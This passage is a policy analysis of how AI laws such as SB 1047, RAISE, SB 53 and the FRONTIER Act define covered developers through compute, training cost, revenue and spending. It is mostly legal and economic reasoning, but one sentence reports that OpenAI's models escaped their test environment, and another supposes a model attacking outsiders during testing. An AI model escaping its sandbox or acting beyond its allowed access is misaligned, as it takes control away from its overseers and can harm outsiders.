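But the estimate doesn't support the conclusion a16z draws from it. The version of RAISE that passed in June counted only "the final training run." If that run is a tenth of the total cost, a company that spends $100 million on it has spent about $1 billion in all, so the threshold would have been much more lenient toward startups than it looked. A startup that follows a published recipe may need fewer experiments, though, so its total could be well below $1 billion. The 90 percent figure would be a problem only if a statute counted research costs and kept the threshold at $100 million.

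If only the final run counts, a developer that pretrains a model in the spring and applies reinforcement learning in the fall could say that the fall run was the final one. The act didn't define the final run, so a large lab could have reported a fraction of what it spent on training. A better version would list the stages that count.

### Two ways to count $50 million

Appenzeller and Perault ask how much Developer A has spent on a model if it fine-tunes it for $10 million after Developer B pretrained it for $40 million.

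| | Count only one's own spending | Count the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Developer B | $40 million | $40 million |
| Developer A | $10 million | $50 million |
| Covered at a $100 million threshold | Neither | Neither |
| Covered at a $45 million threshold | Neither | A only |

The two rules give the same result at $100 million, the threshold that lawmakers in both states chose. They differ at $45 million, where the sum rule covers A and exempts B, even though B spent more. They would also differ at $100 million if B had spent $95 million, because A's $10 million would bring its total to $105 million under the sum rule.

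The sum rule also counts a model's pretraining cost again for each company that builds on it. If a thousand startups fine-tuned B's model, a regulator would attribute a total of $40 billion in pretraining costs to them, although B paid for the pretraining only once. This is a strong objection to using the sum rule to spare startups, because the rule would discourage them from using their cheapest starting point.

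A itself spent $10 million, and the finished model cost $50 million in total. The example is puzzling only when a statute doesn't say which figure it means. A lawmaker who wants to know whether A can afford lawyers should use the first. One who wants to know how capable the model is has some reason to use the second, because the model's abilities come from both rounds of training.

If only a company's own spending counts, a large company could evade the threshold by paying a separate firm to do the pretraining and reporting only its own fine-tuning. The original RAISE Act partly addressed this by defining a "person" to include groups acting in concert. It also provided that if a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over its legal responsibilities. A startup that only downloads published weights is neither acting in concert with the developer nor buying all its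 rights in the model.

### One model at five prices

Their second example is a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons through problems in writing. It then collected about a million examples of that reasoning and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on them. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run cost under $1,000 and that the total, including all related research at Meta and DeepSeek, was close to $1 billion.

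The low figure is probably a little too low. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass over a million examples of 5,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, or about $3,000 at the assumed prices. For the pass to cost less than $1,000, the examples would have to average under about 1,700 tokens, which is short for written reasoning. The figures in the middle of the range come from DeepSeek's own figures for V3 and R1, and from applying the same formula to Llama's 15 trillion training tokens.

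| What the count includes | Running total |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama on R1's reasoning | About $3,000 |
| Turning V3 into R1 | About $300,000 |
| Training V3 | About $6 million |
| Pretraining the Llama model | About $15 million |
| All related research at both companies | About $1 billion |

The first four rows include every main training run by either company that led to this model, and they come to $15 million. The total compute is just under 10^25 operations. So the model would have stayed well below both of SB 1047's main thresholds even if the bill had counted both companies' training. Only the last row exceeds $100 million, and neither California's bill nor New York's required adding two companies' research budgets together.

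But the example does show that a distilled model's cost is a poor guide to its capabilities. RAISE's $5 million test for distilled models applied to the student's final training run, which cost about $3,000 here. Even if R1 had been a frontier model under the act, DeepSeek could have spent more than a thousand times as much on the student and stayed exempt. The clause would have exempted nearly every startup that distills a model, along with nearly every distilled model that anyone might worry about.

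Changing the $5 million threshold would not have solved this. At $1,000 the clause would have covered hobbyists. To tell whether the clause applied, a startup also had to know whether the teacher model had cost more than $100 million to train. Appenzeller notes that a startup may use a public dataset without knowing which model produced it.

### What a statute can settle

A law can deal with most of the accounting problems by specifying whose spending counts, at what prices and over what period. SB 1047 specified the first two reasonably well. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), AGORA's archive copy of the bill, prices computing at the average market rate for cloud services when training starts. A company that owns its chips or has free cloud credits therefore calculates the same cost for a training run as one that pays full price, and it can do so before the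 run begins. The June version of RAISE used published prices for the same purpose, and *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, called that definition "as clear and generous as one could hope."

When a company fine-tuned another developer's model, SB 1047 counted only the company's own computing. The company became a developer under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Those operations cost about $42 million at the assumed prices, so any company that met the compute threshold would also have passed the spending threshold. Developer A would have been exempt and would not have needed to know what B had spent.

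SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over certain "derivatives" of its model, but the definition listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out the cheap fine-tuning that someone might use to remove a model's safeguards, an omission the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

RAISE's $100 million total had no time limit and covered everything a developer had ever spent on frontier models. A company that distilled three models a year at $6 million each would have crossed the threshold in its sixth year, even if it had not grown. Perault is right to object to an open-ended total, but a legislature can fix the problem by setting a time period, as the FRONTIER Act does for company-wide spending.

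#### The European rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

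If A and B in the earlier example paid the same price for computing, A used a quarter as much as B, so it is not a provider. A would become a provider if it spent a little over $13 million. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Llama used about a thousandth of the compute that would have made DeepSeek a provider.

The fallback answers Appenzeller's complaint that a startup can't calculate the number. A startup doesn't need figures from the base model's developer, because it can look up the threshold and count its own operations. The European rule's weakness is that it measures a company's relative share of the work, not how dangerous its modifications are. A company that spends $10 million modifying a base model that cost $20 million becomes a provider, while one that spends the same amount modifying a $1 billion model does not, though the second result is probably much more capable.

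When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definitions, current law at least requires it to consider how easily a person can tell whether they are covered, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### Whether fine-tuning makes a startup a frontier developer

Even without the dollar test, lawmakers have to decide whose operations count when more than one developer trains a model. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all include later training in the total. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York definitions as cumulative, covering the initial training and any fine-tuning or other modification.

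The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the bill's technical specifications. The total includes computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." to an earlier model.

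Suppose the twelve-person contract-review startup downloads an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The model uses 50 billion parameters for each token. The startup fine-tunes it on ten thousand contracts of 10,000 tokens each, which takes 3 × 10^19 operations and costs about $40.

On a broad reading, the startup has trained a frontier model, because the total includes the original run, regardless of who paid for it, plus the startup's own fine-tuning. The $40 it spent on fine-tuning would make it a frontier developer. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released the product and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would have no revenue exemption, because the lowest tier has no minimum size, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

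The narrow reading, that an entity must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, seems better. Every frontier model has by definition crossed the compute threshold, so the extra words about computing power would be redundant if they did not refer to what the entity itself used. Courts usually try to give each phrase some effect. The words "the developer applies" also fit a lab that keeps improving its own model.

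But the bill doesn't settle the matter, and its drafting here is careless. The definition of a frontier developer refers to a subsection that doesn't exist under the bill's numbering. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, which makes little sense in a clause about counting training operations. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is closer to the broad reading, since it calls any entity that has trained "such a model" a frontier developer and omits the words about computing power.

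New York's wording is clearer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has nearly the same sentence about subsequent training, but it covers a developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The contract-review startup would have a strong case that it is exempt in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law as excluding companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, and advises companies in doubt to check their own training against the threshold.

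Congress could copy New York's phrase, or state that another developer's operations don't count unless the two are affiliated or working together. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says companies outside the frontier would have no duties under it. Unless Congress makes such a change, whether he is right depends on how a court reads one sentence.

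In his own draft statute, Dean Ball instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for what the fine-tuning did, and it need not burden startups if the law uses a separate test to decide which developers have expensive duties. It becomes a problem when a law combines it with a compute count that includes the base model and has no size floor.

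### What better drafting cannot fix

A cost threshold can handle shared training, unpublished base-model costs and early research spending if the statute defines its terms and counts only the developer's own spending. The developer can then price its own computing operations from a public list, without needing to know what Meta or DeepSeek spent. Under this rule, the cost test is in effect a compute threshold that rises as chips get cheaper. This helps spare startups, but a regulator learns nothing new about the model from it.

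Distillation is a more serious problem, at least for a threshold meant to find dangerous models, because a student model can be both cheap to train and capable. Its own training cost is little guide to its abilities, while adding the teacher's cost would treat even a poor imitation as if it were the original. Officials would have to test the student to find out what it can do.

The other objection that still holds is that training cost does not measure a company's size. Suppose a seven-person lab with no revenue raises $150 million and spends all of it on one run. At the assumed prices, the run performs about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and crosses both of SB 1047's thresholds. The lab would have owed a safety protocol, a shutdown mechanism and a yearly audit, perhaps with no money left to pay for them. Better accounting would not help, because the lab did spend $150 million. Raising the threshold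 to $200 million would exempt the lab, but at the same prices it would also exempt the Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

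## Company revenue and spending as the dividing line

A seven-person lab with no revenue that spent its last $150 million on one training run would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements, but a revenue threshold would exempt it. a16z sees this exemption as the main advantage of a revenue threshold, while people worried about the model the lab has trained see it as the main defect.

### a16z's case for revenue

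Appenzeller and Perault proposed a revenue threshold in the essay where they criticized cost thresholds. A developer has to build a model, turn it into a product and find customers before earning much, so a revenue threshold would exempt it during its research years. A company with high revenue can also afford lawyers and auditors. They also consider revenue easier to administer than compute or training cost, which is plausible because companies already add up their sales for investors and the tax authorities.

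They admit that even substantial revenue can give a false picture of what a company can afford. A lab that earns $600 million and spends $900 million on computing has no spare cash, although it can presumably still pay for legal advice.

A revenue threshold determines which companies a law covers, not what they must do, so it is a mistake to describe it as a shift from regulating development to regulating use. California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which frontier developers need a safety framework, but it still regulates development because the framework covers how they test, secure and release models.

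#### From $5 million to $550 billion

Appenzeller and Perault discuss three possible thresholds. They reject $5 million, the figure in a Colorado proposal, because it would cover many startups that have just begun selling. They look more favorably on $100 billion, from a Texas proposal, and on the $550 billion cutoff in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest online platforms.

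The $100 billion threshold would exempt OpenAI, which Perault groups with Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. A $70 billion figure that circulated in September is also well below the threshold, and Axios reported that it counted sales through partners in full.

Under the antitrust bill, a platform's owner could meet the $550 billion threshold through either annual sales or market value, and market value was what mattered for most of the companies the bill targeted. Google's parent company took in about $400 billion in 2025, so a law that applied the $550 billion threshold to revenue alone would exempt Google and cover Walmart. By market value, though, even Anthropic would exceed the threshold, having gone public at $1.3 trillion.

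The two figures for OpenAI also show that revenue is not always simple to count. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps a fifth. The lab exceeds SB 53's $500 million threshold if it counts the full price as revenue, but not if it counts only its $480 million share. Accounting standards have rules for such cases, based largely on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. A statute could adopt those rules, but the FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "gross revenues" without defining it.

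#### The startup that reaches $500 million in 15 months

SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. a16z objects that an unnamed startup with $500 million in annualized revenue would be in the same category as Google after about 15 months of sales.

But the law counts the revenue a company has received, not a projection from recent sales. Suppose the startup has trained a frontier model and begins selling in January, and its monthly revenue grows by the same amount each month, reaching $42 million in the 15th month.

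| | Revenue in the calendar year | Status under SB 53 in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $217 million | Frontier developer |
| Second year, at the same pace of growth | $617 million | Large frontier developer |

The startup would become a large frontier developer at the start of its third year, nine months after its annualized revenue reached $500 million. Until then it would have only the duties that apply regardless of revenue, which include transparency reports and whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

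Even then, the $350,000 compliance bill from the earlier example would be less than 0.06 percent of the company's second-year revenue. The company could afford to comply even if the real bill were several times larger. a16z is right that the company would be far smaller than Google, but that doesn't mean the company couldn't pay.

The complaint may grow stronger with time, because inflation lowers a fixed dollar threshold in real terms. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years would buy about what $372 million buys today. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments to the experts advising California, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. Legislators could easily index a revenue threshold to inflation, but no published index tracks how much compute a dangerous model needs.

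### Labs that train before they earn

A developer can train a frontier model with investors' money years before it has a product. Several labs have raised enough to do so. The last column of the table below shows how much compute each lab could buy, at the chip prices assumed earlier, if it spent all the money it has raised on one training run.

| Lab | Money raised | Training operations it could buy |
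|---|---|---|
| Humans&, founded by former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google | $480 million in January 2026 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| AMI Labs, co-founded by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | $1.03 billion in March 2026 | 7.4 × 10^26 |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

None of the three had a product on sale when it raised this money. No lab would spend all its funds on one training run, but a third of what each raised would be enough for a run of more than 10^26 operations. A revenue threshold would exempt all three from the heavier duties, whatever they trained.

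Appenzeller answers that lawmakers should leave researchers alone until a product reaches the market. That makes sense for harms to customers, such as bad medical advice, because a lab with no customers has none to harm. But regulating only at release does not address the theft of a model's weights, or a model that attacks outsiders during a test. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment before OpenAI had sold access to them.

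Revenue understates the reach of a developer that releases its model's weights for free. Such a developer may have millions of users and little income, while a rival that charges a subscription for the same model earns billions. Revenue is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous models, although it is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply with a regulation.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

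A spending threshold avoids part of this problem because a lab has to spend money before it has a model. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulation triggered by features of the company. Its sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Because plans count, a well-funded lab could be covered before it finishes training its first model.

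They chose this approach partly because they expect rules on use to be burdensome, contrary to what a16z argues. Their example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. (Ball and Ramakrishnan make this employer a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that merely used AI. The example works for a larger employer.)

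Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating by model because the features that make a model powerful keep changing. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it reasoned at length before answering. They think training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators would have had trouble predicting such a model, but they could easily have seen that OpenAI was one of the companies spending the most on AI.

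The paper's best argument is that some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that approves releases. Dangers can also arise from a combination of models. One model might be able to carry out long tasks but lack any knowledge of pathogens, while a weaker one has that knowledge, and both could pass if evaluated separately.

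Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulating drugs one at a time makes sense because a drug company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. A bank's safe product, however, can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. Similarly, a frontier developer keeps changing its models and guarding them against new attacks after release. The comparison works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. Published weights are more like the pill because the developer no longer controls them.

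Their approach would also make some duties easier to write. If a law requires a report with each new model, lawyers have to decide whether a fine-tuned or slightly altered version is new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, with extra reports before major decisions.

#### Evasion, cheap models and vague definitions

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Banking regulators look at common control, for example, and labor law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such maneuvers to be obvious, because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

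They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less. They reply that society would still need to study the most advanced developers, where new risks are likely to appear first, but say they have no very good answer for everyone else. They favor large investments in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict rules on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. A company-based trigger can therefore identify the organizations most likely to create new dangers, but it will miss some developers that can reproduce existing ones.

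Another weakness of the sample statute is that it counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical person's. A carmaker with a $2 billion self-driving program could argue for years about whether its models qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the text only as an illustration, but any spending test needs some definition of this kind.

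Proponents of a company-based threshold expect it to need fewer revisions than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. This argument was more convincing in 2025, when they counted five to ten such firms in the United States. AMI Labs has since raised more than $1 billion in its first large funding round, so a new lab can now reach the proposed threshold by spending quickly.

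A related idea comes from finance, where self-regulatory organizations write rules for brokers under government supervision. Executive branch officials are considering a version for AI that would bind every frontier developer, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Such a body could update its rules faster than Congress can, but someone would still have to define "frontier developer."

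### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines tests for compute, revenue and spending. Representative Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small lab can have one of the most advanced models, and whether the bill covers that lab depends on how it combines the tests.

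| Tier | Tests | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, summaries of risks from internal use every three months, registration |
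| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization, with reports at least every six months |

Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. Even the smallest frontier developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To register, a large frontier developer must pay a fee and disclose its owners. If it is privately held, it must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more.

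The top and middle tiers differ in what is checked as well as how often. In the middle tier, an auditor examines whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. In the top tier, a licensed verification organization must judge whether the framework is adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If the organization recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

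A lab leaves the bottom tier only if it meets both financial tests. One that spent $20 billion in 36 months but had $49 million in revenue would stay there and would not need a framework or an audit. It would still have the basic duties, although the sponsors' June draft would have exempted it from those too.

Those basic duties are lighter for an unreleased model. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the FRONTIER Act defines as making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outside evaluators doesn't count. A lab that deploys no models would therefore not have to publish transparency reports or send summaries of internal risks. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its work in an emergency. But officials might not know about an emergency, because nobody would have been required to assess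 the model beforehand.

Dropping the revenue test from the middle tier would fix this without covering ordinary startups. A lab that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can usually pay for an audit. Some labs will have run out of money by then, but the under secretary who administers the law could give them more time or pay for the audit. Replacing "both" with "either" would be a mistake, because a startup that earned $51 million over three years and trained one model just above the threshold would then need a framework and an audit.

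The tiers could still change if the bill advances. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to pass binding safeguards as stalled.

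### Six companies and every test

The following companies are invented. The compute column counts only the operations each company performed itself.

| Company | Compute for its largest model | Revenue last year | AI spending last year | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab without revenue | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Application company | 3 × 10^19, fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 | $600 million | $80 million | $150 million |
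| Leading lab | 5 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 5 × 10^25 | $200 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| Startup just above 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $40 million | $70 million |
| Conglomerate with a small forecasting model | 10^21 | $600 billion | $2 billion, on narrow systems | $5 billion |

The next table shows which tests cover them. "Basic" means only the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

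| Test | Lab without revenue | Application company | Leading lab | Foreign developer | Startup | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk presumption | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047: compute and training cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Basic | No | Full | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Basic | Basic or none | Very large | No | No | No |
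| Anthropic's framework: 10^25, plus AI revenue or spending | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion a year | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| More than $5 million in revenue alone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than $100 billion in revenue alone | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| More than $550 billion in revenue alone | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

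The revenue-only tests do worst because, at either $100 billion or $550 billion, they cover only the conglomerate, whose model predicts demand for groceries and spare parts. a16z proposes revenue as an exemption within a law that could also have other tests, but adding another test would not cover the two labs that the revenue threshold had already exempted.

A lab that spends heavily but has no revenue wrongly escapes the heavier duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test both cover it, because under each of them high spending can substitute for revenue. Neither would cover the lab if it had spent $900 million last year and planned to spend no more than that this year.

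The FRONTIER Act could wrongly cover the application company, depending on whether a court adds the base model's operations to the company's own. The company's $600 million in revenue makes no difference under the state laws, because it has not trained a frontier model. The Anthropic row assumes only the company's own operations count. If the base model's operations also counted, the company's revenue would bring it under the framework too, provided all of that revenue comes from AI.

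All the proposals except the two highest revenue thresholds cover the leading lab, but partly because of the numbers chosen for this example. If its largest model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, the lab would have no duties under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, despite earning $30 billion. This is realistic, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would still cover the lab. This case is the best evidence in the table for looking at the company as well as the model.

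Only the EU's test and the $5 million revenue threshold cover the foreign developer. Whether the other tests should cover it depends on what its model can do. AISI has found that Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones at hacking. Lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the developer, if American officials could enforce the duties abroad. But Anthropic's framework would exempt it because its revenue and spending are modest.

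The EU's presumption of systemic risk probably covers the startup by mistake. The startup can argue that its model poses no such risk, but preparing that argument would take a small team away from its research. The $5 million revenue threshold also covers the startup and gives it no similar way to contest this.

### Staying just below a threshold

A company near a threshold has a reason to stop growing, or to appear to have stopped. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with just under 50.

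Suppose a frontier lab has spent $1.2 billion over 36 months and earned $49 million in revenue. Signing a $2 million contract would move it into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. If the extra duties cost $3 million a year, they would cost more than the contract brings in. But the lab spends an average of $33 million a month, so a year of duties would cost less than three days' spending, too little to justify turning away customers. The lab might still delay the contract for a few months if it didn't want to reveal its investors.

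A developer's status is less likely to jump suddenly under the bill's 36-month window than under a test based on a single year's figures. Officials would apply the tests on the first day of each month, and a developer that newly qualified for a higher tier would have at least 90 days to comply. The fast-growing startup described earlier would pass $50 million in total revenue in its sixth month of sales but stay in the bottom tier until its AI spending reached $1 billion.

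The spending test also discourages safety work, because the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation along with money spent on training. A lab that had spent $990 million could enter the middle tier by paying $15 million for extra safety tests. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends leaving out work done only to reduce risks to society. This would remove the disincentive, but it would also tempt labs to label ordinary research as safety work. The paper also recommends itemized accounts, which would help officials catch such mislabeling.

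The bill counts "amounts paid or incurred," so it is also unclear how it would treat free computing, such as cloud credits that an investor gives a lab. SB 1047 avoided this problem by pricing all computing at market rates.

### Whose money counts

Without a rule on affiliates, a company could easily avoid a revenue threshold by training its models in one subsidiary and selling access to them through another. The first subsidiary would be a frontier developer with no revenue, and the second would not count as a frontier developer. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both prevent this by adding together the revenue of companies under common control.

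The rule can treat a small lab as a large company because it counts the revenue of other businesses under the same control. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which earns well over $5 billion a year from rockets and satellite internet, so xAI would pass the FRONTIER Act's highest revenue test even if its models earned nothing. That seems right, because the parent company can afford the lawyers. The result is less sensible if a private equity fund controls both a nine-person lab and a chain of dental clinics. The clinics' revenue would count toward the lab's total, though the fund might not intend to spend it on the lab. Most venture-backed startups would avoid this, since a venture firm with a minority stake usually doesn't control the company.

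The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate also appears to contain a mistake. It covers an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary." Read literally, this omits a parent company that owns its AI lab directly. A court might well decide that Congress meant to include direct ownership, but it would be safer to change the phrase to "directly or through an intermediary" before the bill passes.
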